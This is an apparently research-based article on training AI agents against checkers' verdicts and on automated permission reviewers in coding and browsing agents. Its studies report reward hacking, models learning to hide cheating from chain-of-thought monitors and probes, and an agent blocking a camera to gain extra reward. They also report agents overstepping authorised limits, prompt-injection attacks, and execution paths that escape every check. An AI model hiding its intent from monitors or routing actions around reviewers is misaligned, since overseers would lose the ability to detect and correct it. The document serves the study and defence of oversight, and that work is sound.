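In the ToolSafe and TRIAD tests, a rejection changed the text the agent read but not its parameters. Researchers have also tried three ways of training a model on the verdicts. *Penalising* subtracts reward from episodes that the checker flags. *Dropping* deletes those episodes from the training data. *Approval training* rewards an action because an overseer expects it to be useful, before anyone has seen the outcome.

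Most of the evidence on penalising and dropping concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model gets its reward without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that grade its code. The checkers in these experiments score episodes without blocking anything, but their penalties enter the reward the same way a veto penalty does. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to what a language-model agent would learn from its gatekeeper.

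### Penalising the written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. When a model plans to cheat, this text often reveals the plan to a checker. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which tested what happens when verdicts on the reasoning become part of the reward. They trained a model on programming tasks whose tests it could pass without writing working code. The model lost reward whenever a second language model found signs of cheating in the chain of thought.

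Under light training pressure, the penalty made the model more capable and better behaved. Under heavier pressure, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its chain of thought no longer revealed the intention, so the checker flagged the cheating less often.

To isolate the effect on the reasoning, Baker and colleagues showed the checker in this experiment the model's reasoning but not its code edits or tool calls. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that cautiously favours training with checkers, relays Josh Levy's objection that, with the actions hidden, cleaning up the reasoning was the easiest way to avoid the penalty. If the checker had seen both, he argues, the model might have found it easier to solve the problem honestly. A gatekeeper for tool calls does see the action, so the result applies most directly to gatekeepers that rely on the agent's stated reasons.

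Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predict when a model's reasoning will become misleading by comparing the reward for the final output with the reward for the reasoning. The two conflict if the output reward favours cheating while the reasoning reward punishes any mention of it. A reward for reasoning in French would be unrelated to the output reward, because it conflicts with neither cheating nor honesty. In their experiments, conflicting rewards made the reasoning less informative and were hard for the models to optimise, while unrelated rewards did no damage.

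Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not stop it from becoming misleading. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026), Drori and colleagues penalised only the outputs and found that this could still happen. They give two causes. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise the habit to its reasoning. And because later text depends on earlier text, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces the reasoning too. In two of three settings, their two countermeasures made the reasoning more informative without reducing task performance, according to their summary, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*. Rohin Shah, commenting on the group's earlier note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), cautioned that it used a single task and a cheat that needed little or no reasoning. A model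 can more easily leave a plan out of its reasoning if it doesn't need the reasoning to form the plan.

Some released models have had this kind of training by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that rewards had depended on the chain of thought in some training runs for several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear decline in how well checkers could read these models, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy against such training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error that Anthropic reported, which exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's finding suggests that limited exposure does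 not necessarily make the reasoning useless as evidence, but neither company was running a controlled experiment.

### Penalising or dropping flagged answers

Suppose a model writes four answers to one programming problem. One passes by cheating, one is correct, and two are wrong. A passing answer earns 3.5 points and a wrong one 0.5. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares each answer's score with the group average and makes above-average answers more likely. The table shows how far each score is from that average, before a rescaling step, when the checker flags only the cheat.

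| Answer | No checker | Penalty of 3 | Flagged answer dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat | +1.5 | −0.75 | no update |
| Correct | +1.5 | +2.25 | +2 |
| Each wrong answer | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1 |

Penalizing a flagged cheat discourages the model from repeating it, whereas dropping the cheat from training only keeps the model from learning from it. If the checker misses the cheat, both methods reinforce it as strongly as if there were no checker. If the checker flags a correct answer by mistake, the penalty discourages good work, while dropping the answer only loses a useful training example.

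*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared these methods on a small model, Qwen3-4B, using the same rewards. The model answered without a chain of thought, and a flaw in the grading program let it replace the tests. One checker was a larger language model, and the other was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads Qwen3-4B's internal activations. The researchers trained ten models for each setting and counted a run as failed if cheats outnumbered correct answers or the answers became mostly useless.

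All the runs without a checker failed, and so did most of those with a penalty. The models gradually learned to write cheats that the language-model checker accepted. Models trained with the probe first adopted cheats that it had misclassified from the start. After cheating had become common, their internal activations also shifted in a way that lowered the probe's score.

Artificial checkers with random errors did as well or better, even at 70 percent accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. The penalty arithmetic from the section on proofs shows why random errors are tolerable. If a checker is right 90 percent of the time, a cheating attempt scores 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. If the model can solve 35 percent of the problems, an honest attempt scores 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. Honest attempts score higher than cheating as long as the model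 can solve more than 20 percent of the problems and the checker keeps its accuracy, but the real checkers lost accuracy as the model adapted to them.

Even when the checker's errors are random, the model may never reach the honest policy. *Steering RL Training*, an earlier study of the same task with three runs per setting, describes a run in which cheating spread even though the checker was 90 percent accurate. Most honest answers were still wrong and earned only 0.5, so training favored a cheat that earned 0.8 on average. Easier problems reduce this risk by giving the model more honest successes to learn from. In the later study, the failure rate without a checker fell from 100 to 60 percent when the model could initially solve about half the problems instead of a fifth.

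Wong and colleagues found that dropping flagged answers when the checker was a probe completely prevented one type of concealment, the shift in activations, although some models still found cheats that the probe misread. Dropping brought no benefit when the checker was a language model. The earlier study found that even with perfectly accurate flagging, dropping left a cheating rate of 0.9 percent, compared with almost zero for a penalty. Some correct answers also tampered with the tests, and because these stayed in the training data, the tampering continued. In another run, the probe flagged more than half of the answers, and the cheats it missed came to dominate the few that remained.

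### When concealment appears

Stronger penalties reduced cheating more but also pushed the model harder to satisfy the checker instead of doing the task. The harshest setting Wong and colleagues tried combined a double-weight penalty with one that grew with the probe's score. In 40 percent of those runs, the final model gave only incorrect answers because it had learned to satisfy the probe at the expense of the programming task.

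In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about strong penalties. They trained models on programming tasks where cheating arose naturally, and penalised them when a probe detected deception. Some models evaded the probe by shifting their activations, and others by writing text that it misjudged. But combining a large penalty with strong *KL regularisation*, a training term that discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour, reliably kept the models honest.

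The two studies disagree about what causes the shift in activations. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute it to ordinary drift during training, which happens with or without a penalty, and argue on theoretical grounds that the penalty itself encourages only misleading text. Wong and colleagues think the penalty is enough to cause the shift. Their results with dropping support this view, since the models trained that way also ran for hundreds of steps but didn't show the shift. The disagreement matters to developers who plan to inspect a model's internals after penalising it, because a shift that training rewards is more likely to defeat the inspection than random drift is.

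The checker's quality also matters. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises an experiment in which the research organisation FAR trained models with a lie detector. When the detector caught fewer than about 70 percent of lies, models trained on their own answers learned to evade it and lied more than 85 percent of the time. Models lied less than 25 percent of the time when the detector caught more than about 80 percent of lies, when KL regularisation was strong, or when training was off-policy.

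Several checkers may be harder to fool than one. In an Anthropic experiment that the essay also describes, researchers deliberately trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide flaws in code. The model's reasoning helped it get past a checker that read only the code, and past another that read both the code and the reasoning. When the researchers trained it against both checkers at once, it could no longer use its reasoning to hide flaws better without alerting the checker that read its reasoning.

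A checker's accuracy before training poorly predicts how useful it will be during training. Wong and colleagues tested four language models as checkers. All four performed about equally on a fixed set of examples, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy once the model being trained began to adapt. The researchers also trained a probe on examples of cheating from three earlier runs. It suppressed cheating in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones, but in the new runs the model's activations shifted about as much as they had with the ordinary probe. A model can therefore become harder to inspect even when its behaviour appears to have improved.

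Better design did help in two other tasks. In a medical chat task, the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. A stricter threshold, easier questions and a more capable checker cut such agreement by 23 percentage points without reducing accuracy. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, similar changes reduced fabrication by 86 points with a language-model checker but by only 9 points with a probe. The probe detected about 30 percent of the fabrications that emerged during training.

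### Rewarding a plan before its outcome is known

Penalties discourage actions a checker dislikes, but the rest of the agent's reward still comes from results. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed building the agent around approval instead. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* gives his definition of such an agent as one that picks the action its human operator would rate most highly after reflection. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* contrasts this with a goal-directed machine, which picks whatever it expects to bring about a chosen result. An approval-directed agent considering whether to disable its gatekeeper would base its decision on whether the operator would endorse that action, however much it might help with the task.

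Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". With a discount factor γ, ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

MONA chooses it to maximise

reward now + overseer's approval now

The overseer sets the approval by estimating how much the action will help later, without seeing its consequences. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only if the overseer can see how each step helps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on this approval has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent does. The approval-trained agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current action, so it may learn to mislead the overseer about that action.

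Experiments in three settings compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same rewards. The first two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash.

- *Programming.* The model wrote tests for a problem and then code to pass them. A language model rewarded it for valid tests but did not check how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and scored highly on them with poor code. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests and higher on a separate, thorough set.
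- *Loans.* The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. Nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The ordinary model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the checker hardly ever found a mention of it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the form, its decisions changed. The MONA model reached roughly the best score available without nationality, and the same change had no effect on it.
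- *Blocks.* In a simple grid world, the agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a block go in. The agent could block the camera and push in two. Each step cost 0.01. If the honest route took 6 steps and the other took 15, they would be worth 0.94 and 1.85. The ordinary agent blocked the camera, and the MONA agent did not, since blocking it brought no immediate reward or approval.

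A mistake in one experiment casts doubt on the loan results as further evidence that penalties cause concealment. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the checker's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out of the text and passed the information on indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the original model already tended not to mention nationality. The reward for accurate decisions was enough to produce the hidden signal, and the penalty may have contributed little.

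MONA's protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In another version of the loan test, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used its score as the approval. The model being trained learned to influence the frozen copy through its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. A prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders might foresee a high score without considering whether the method was acceptable. A veto layer's verdict is therefore suitable as approval if it is based on the agent's proposal rather than on what happened afterwards.

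The tradeoff is some loss of capability. Almost by definition, a MONA agent earns less measured reward than an ordinary one, and it can't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at the time but later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated that move poorly in advance. In the block world, poor approval made it harder for the agent to do the task. Letting it optimise over more steps restored its performance, but with too many steps it blocked the camera again.

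MONA also does not prevent cheating that fits within a single step. An agent can delete the wrong files with one tool call, so MONA would complement a gatekeeper instead of replacing it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they expected people to be able to detect and correct those systems' mistakes. They intended it for later systems whose strategies people cannot evaluate.

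### Whether to train against the checker

Opponents of training on a checker's verdicts want the checker to remain a valid test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of this argument: "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak checker to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

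The essay summarises a calculation by Matt MacDermott that shows how much less useful a test can become when models are trained to pass it. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate models are safe, and a test passes 90 percent of the safe ones and 10 percent of the others. A developer who discards every model that fails is left with 9 safe and 9 unsafe models, so each remaining model has a 50 percent chance of being safe, up from 10 percent. If the developer instead trains every model to pass, and models can easily learn to pass without becoming safe, all 100 will pass and the chance that any one of them is safe will stay at about 10 percent.

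Supporters reply that an agent that never learns from its vetoes will keep proposing harmful actions, and the gatekeeper will eventually miss one. The drone that flew well only with its filter on is one such agent. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the Qwen experiments, adds that all training uses some imperfect measure of good behaviour. A model could also learn to satisfy human raters dishonestly, yet developers routinely train on their ratings. Nanda thinks experiments should determine which measures are safe to train on. Bronson Schoen answered that developers tend to adopt a useful method until somebody proves that it causes concealment. Schoen argued that they should first have to show that it does not, using a detector they kept out of training.

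Both sides could agree on what to measure. The share of an agent's actions that do harm is

share of actions that are harmful proposals × miss rate

Suppose 5 percent of an agent's proposals are harmful and the gatekeeper misses 10 percent of those. Then 0.5 percent of all proposals are harmful and get through. If training on vetoes cuts harmful proposals to 1 percent but raises the miss rate to 60 percent, 0.6 percent get through, slightly more than before, even though vetoes of harmful proposals fall from 4.5 percent of all proposals to 0.4 percent. Training on vetoes is worthwhile only if harmful proposals fall by a larger factor than the miss rate rises, and no one can tell from the gatekeeper's own records whether they have.

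This is the main reason for using separate checkers, some for training and others for monitoring. Nanda prefers training against a frozen probe to retraining the probe every hundred steps, because a developer can probably still build a working probe after training against a frozen one. But separate checkers often share weaknesses. When Wong and colleagues trained models against one language-model checker, its accuracy fell by 43 percent, and three other checkers not used in the training lost 30 to 34 percent on the same answers. The monitoring checker should therefore be a different kind of checker from the training one, for example one that examines the database after a call instead of reading the agent's text.

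Another compromise is to train only the agent's response to a veto, not its first proposal. If a checker flags 5 percent of a model's actions, *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* suggests training only the corrective step that follows each flag. The checker should then continue to flag about 5 percent, and a fall in that rate would be a sign that the training had spread to first proposals. To prevent this, *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* also proposes putting the correction in a separate set of adjustable parameters that the program loads only after a flag. This approach keeps the checker's test valid, but the agent depends on the checker as much as before.

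*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours deriving a general principle from each detected failure and training the model to reason from that principle. Its author expects this to cause less concealment than penalising the failure alone, because the principle also covers versions of the behaviour that the checker would miss. The two methods still need to be compared directly.

No lab appears to have said publicly that it trains its models on denials from deployed gatekeepers. OpenAI came close in an account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. During monitored internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods behaved in ways that earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on that behavior, and strengthened the model and its safeguards before restoring access. The account does not mention using blocked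 actions as training data.

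## Human and automated approval in deployed agents

Deployed coding agents first relied on users to approve or reject their actions. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code showed a permission prompt before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer models that make most of these decisions instead. Both companies argue that people make them poorly, and Anthropic has measured people's performance.

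### People at the permission prompt

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. By August the share was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes the high rate to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading requests after approving many routine ones. But a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because if one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent. Testing whether people notice dangerous commands requires showing them some.

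Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were under evaluation but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran either way. The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The published counts imply this breakdown:

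| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a tester had checked everything that auto mode allowed, the total caught would have risen from 937 to 943. People also rejected a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

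The testers worked in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. A developer whose own database was at stake might read more carefully, but people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The study is therefore strong evidence that people can approve obviously dangerous commands without noticing, but the rate at which they catch them in real work may not be 13.6 percent. The decline over time is also less certain than it looks, because each tester saw only one planted command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may include more of the testers who clicked quickly from the start.

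The comparison with auto mode is also incomplete because Anthropic gives no false-block rates for the study. A gatekeeper that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. A clearly dangerous command in the middle of an unrelated task is also an easy case for a classifier that compares each action with the user's request. In a commentary with the same title as Anthropic's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constant prompting but points out that auto mode still missed 11 percent of the commands.

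Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They probably reject many of those plans because they want a different approach, not because the plan is dangerous. Still, the same people who approve nearly every command evidently do read and judge plans, perhaps because reviewing a plan involves only one decision, about something they care about. This is a reason to ask people fewer and larger questions.

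Many users had already stopped answering minor approval prompts, so their alternative to an automated reviewer was no reviewer. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that approved some shell commands automatically. About 5 percent allowed every command, and another 43 percent had rules broad enough to have the same effect, such as one allowing anything that starts with "python", since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff, including one that let its agent, Codex, start a second copy of itself with the safeguards off.

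### Auto mode in Claude Code

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects those that match a pattern, and proposes a command to delete them. In auto mode, the proposed command goes through the following checks:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, deny it, or force a prompt. While auto mode is on, it suspends allow rules as broad as the one for Python.
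2. It approves actions that only read information, and most edits to files inside the project folder. The deletion is neither, so it goes on to the classifier.
3. The classifier, a second language model, gives a one-word verdict. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
4. If that verdict is to block, the same model judges the action again, this time reasoning in writing first. It should reject the deletion, because the request was vague, the command is irreversible, and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer.
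5. The denial goes back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.

After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, a run with no user present ended at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, reaching the limit no longer ends such a run. The action stays blocked, but the agent keeps working and can keep rewording the rejected request. According to the same documentation, most denials now give only the name of the rule that the action broke, such as "Data Exfiltration", with no written explanation. In the ToolSafe experiments, agents resisted attacks better with a full analysis than with a bare rating, so the shorter message may leave agents more vulnerable.

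The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision, for example by asserting that the user had already approved the action. It does not receive tool results either, because an attacker's planted instructions usually arrive in them. A separate detector scans the results and adds a warning to the agent's context if they look like an attack. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then also blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

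The classifier often can't check what a command refers to. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | Measure | First verdict only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic staff | false blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
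| 52 real cases of overreach | misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The set also excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder to detect. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a forced push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

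Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo then ran a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Because these were deliberate attacks, the results don't measure how far the 17 percent miss rate for ordinary overreach has fallen.

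A third company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But with every check switched off, attacks on Claude models still succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to catch. The test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time when Codex ran unrestricted and 5.83 percent with the reviewer on. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

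### Codex and its sandbox

OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, makes far fewer decisions because Codex works inside a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review. When Codex needs to do something the sandbox blocks, such as downloading a package or editing a file elsewhere on the computer, it submits a request, and Auto-review, a second Codex agent, decides whether to allow it.

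That agent receives more information than Claude Code's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it usually reads the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, so it can check who owns job abc123. But because it reads tool results, it can also be exposed to text an attacker has put in them.

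After a denial, Codex gets the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. It must find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. A user can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied. The reviewer then considers the action again and may still refuse it if its policy doesn't let users override that type of denial.

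Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

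The snapshot doesn't show whether each of the seven denials was correct. OpenAI's main measure of false blocks has a similar problem. The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that users had approved, which suggests a false-block rate of 0.9 percent if the users were right. Anthropic's tester study gives reason to doubt that they always were, so some of the 0.9 percent may be dangerous requests that users wrongly approved.

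Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases to measure misses. The reviewer caught 90.3 percent of overreach cases and 99.3 percent of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or steal secrets and files. When they added attacks that deleted or tampered with data, its catch rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2 percent. They attribute most of the additional misses to cases that the reviewer judged not serious enough to block, a judgment the researchers often shared.

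### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

An agent that browses the web reads text from strangers on almost every page, so prompt injection is the main danger. Google's Chrome browser guards its Gemini agent with a separate model called the User Alignment Critic, which Parker (2025) describes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. A planning model reads the pages and proposes each click or entry. The critic then checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal and vetoes it if it doesn't. The planner receives feedback and tries again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.

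The critic receives only a description of the proposed action, not the unfiltered page content, so a malicious page cannot instruct it directly. Parker acknowledges that this gives the critic less context but argues that approving or rejecting an action is simpler than planning one. However, a page that has misled the planner can still influence which action it proposes, and the critic might approve an action chosen to look relevant to the user's goal.

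Google supplements the critic with fixed rules that require the user's confirmation before the agent visits banking or medical sites or signs in with a stored password. According to *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026), Chrome also requires explicit human approval before an agent finalises a contract, submits a financial transaction or sends a mass email. Neither account gives a miss rate or a false-block rate, so nobody outside Google can compare the critic with the two coding reviewers.

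### Why most vetoes may be mistaken

As with the StepShield detectors, when harmful actions are rare, many vetoes are mistaken, even at auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4 percent. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 reviewed actions is harmful and that auto mode's March error rates apply. Out of 100,000 actions, the classifier blocks 83 of the 100 harmful ones. It also blocks 0.4 percent of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is about 400. Roughly five in six of the 483 vetoes are therefore mistaken.

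The proportion depends heavily on how often the agent proposes something harmful, which neither company has published:

| Harmful actions | Correct vetoes | Misses | False blocks | Share of vetoes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

At these error rates, correct vetoes outnumber mistaken ones only if more than about 1 action in 200 is harmful. As developers train agents to overreach less, a growing share of the vetoes will be mistakes, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same.

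The arithmetic also explains why auto mode has a second stage. With the first stage alone, the classifier would block 93 of the 100 harmful actions but also about 8,500 harmless ones. Adding the second stage avoids more than 8,000 of those false blocks but lets through about ten more harmful actions.

Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that about 10 percent of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may well be, but at the March rate of denying harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless reviewed actions would also have about a 10 percent chance of containing a denial.

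Suppose a developer trained the agent with a penalty of 5 points for every veto. A harmful action would lose 4.15 points on average, because the classifier catches 83 percent of harmful actions, and a harmless action would lose 0.02. If the false blocks were random, this would still be a good training signal, as it was with the randomly mistaken checkers in the Qwen3-4B experiments.

But false blocks are more common for some kinds of action than others. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on routine operations tasks and found that it wrongly blocked 9 percent of authorised actions in low-impact settings and 35 percent in high-impact ones, such as restarting a live service. If the 400 false blocks all fell on 2,000 legitimate requests to delete old files, each request would lose 1 point on average. That could be enough to make the agent stop deleting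 old files even when users ask.

A developer could avoid most of this by having people check the vetoes and penalising only the ones they confirm. Reading 483 vetoes is feasible, unlike reading all 100,000 actions. Users' overrides are easier to collect but are a poor source of corrections, because these users approve 97 percent of what they see. Harmful actions that were approved are much harder to find, since a reviewer in this example would have to read about 5,900 approved actions for each harmful one.

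In the products themselves, a mistaken veto usually costs no more than one extra attempt.

### Limits that the user never stated

Newer figures on both coding reviewers, published in November 2026, are far worse than the companies' own. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete outdated files for a range of support tickets without saying whose files it may delete. The agent should delete only the user's own files, but when it proposed to delete a colleague's, the reviewer approved.

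During these runs, the reviewers approved 54 to 93 percent of the actions that went beyond what the task allowed. They blocked authorised actions about as often as unauthorised ones, so this sample provides no statistical evidence that they could tell the two apart.

The unauthorised actions were mostly due to incomplete instructions, since 132 of the 143 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool output. The researchers then added one sentence to each request, for example that the agent may delete only files belonging to this user and this project. Each reviewer judged the same recorded actions with and without the added sentence.

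| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell together, which can happen only when the gatekeeper gets better information. A stronger model did not have this effect, and it brought no improvement for Codex or Qwen Code. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the model refused to carry out the second-stage review and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

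Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of hiding tool results from the classifier, giving the same actions to nine models under a common procedure. Without the stated limits, adding tool results did not reduce misses. With the limits stated, it reduced them from 9 to 2 percent, and for job cancellations from 60 to 4 percent. A cancellation command contains only a job number, and the owner's name appears only in the results of an earlier query. Anthropic's protection against planted text can therefore lead to more misses, at least in tasks of this type. The study included no attacks on the reviewer, so it does not show whether the protection justifies the additional misses.

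More information doesn't help if the reviewer fails to act on it. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. With the limits stated, it rated 30 unauthorised actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but it approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

Stating the limits in the request produced the largest improvement. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks this way, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25 to 94 percent for Claude Code and from 34 to 99 percent for Codex. A veto with a precise reason can supply the same information, but only after the agent has made a bad proposal and the reviewer has caught it. However, the sentences stating the limits came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users rarely know in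 advance every limit that will matter.

### Actions that never reach the reviewer

A gatekeeper's error rate covers only the actions it inspects. In the April test by Ji and colleagues, Claude Code made 253 changes, and 93 (36.8 percent) were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode approves without consulting the classifier. Anthropic reasons that developers can review and reverse such edits later. But some of the project folders contained files that controlled live operations. When the usual command for deleting stored data was missing, the agent edited the list of stored items directly, which had the same effect. It used the tool that was available and wasn't trying to evade the classifier.

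Overall, auto mode let 81 percent of the unsafe changes through. The classifier missed 70 percent of those it inspected, and another 51 unsafe edits never reached the classifier, so better judgement on its part could not have stopped them. Both percentages are consistent with the 17 percent that Anthropic reported in March, because Ji and colleagues designed their tasks to place permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

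Running a program can also have effects that its name does not reveal. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command that the user had requested. In one, a compiled deployment tool also overwrote a source file. In the other, a command to update a database also deleted three of its tables. The paper's own system first runs each command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. In the database case, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the reviewer could justify a block without reading the program. The trial run added about half a second to each approved command. The warehouse rover's gatekeeper also predicted an action's effects before allowing it, but used a formula instead of a trial run.

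In Code Mode, a newer feature of Claude Code, the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls. The classifier reviews the program once before it runs but doesn't review each call inside it. The user's deny rules still apply to those calls, although the agent can write some commands in forms that the rules don't match.

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, studied coverage more generally. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and eight places where a developer can put a check. A gateway between the agent and its online tools covers only one path with certainty. The agent program's own permission system covers five. Five other paths escape every check placed anywhere above the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles all access to files and networks:

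- file or network operations that a tool carries out directly inside the agent program
- requests to another program on the same computer, which then acts or passes them on
- tasks left with a scheduler to run later
- background processes that continue after the approved call has ended
- requests that an outside tool server sends back to the agent

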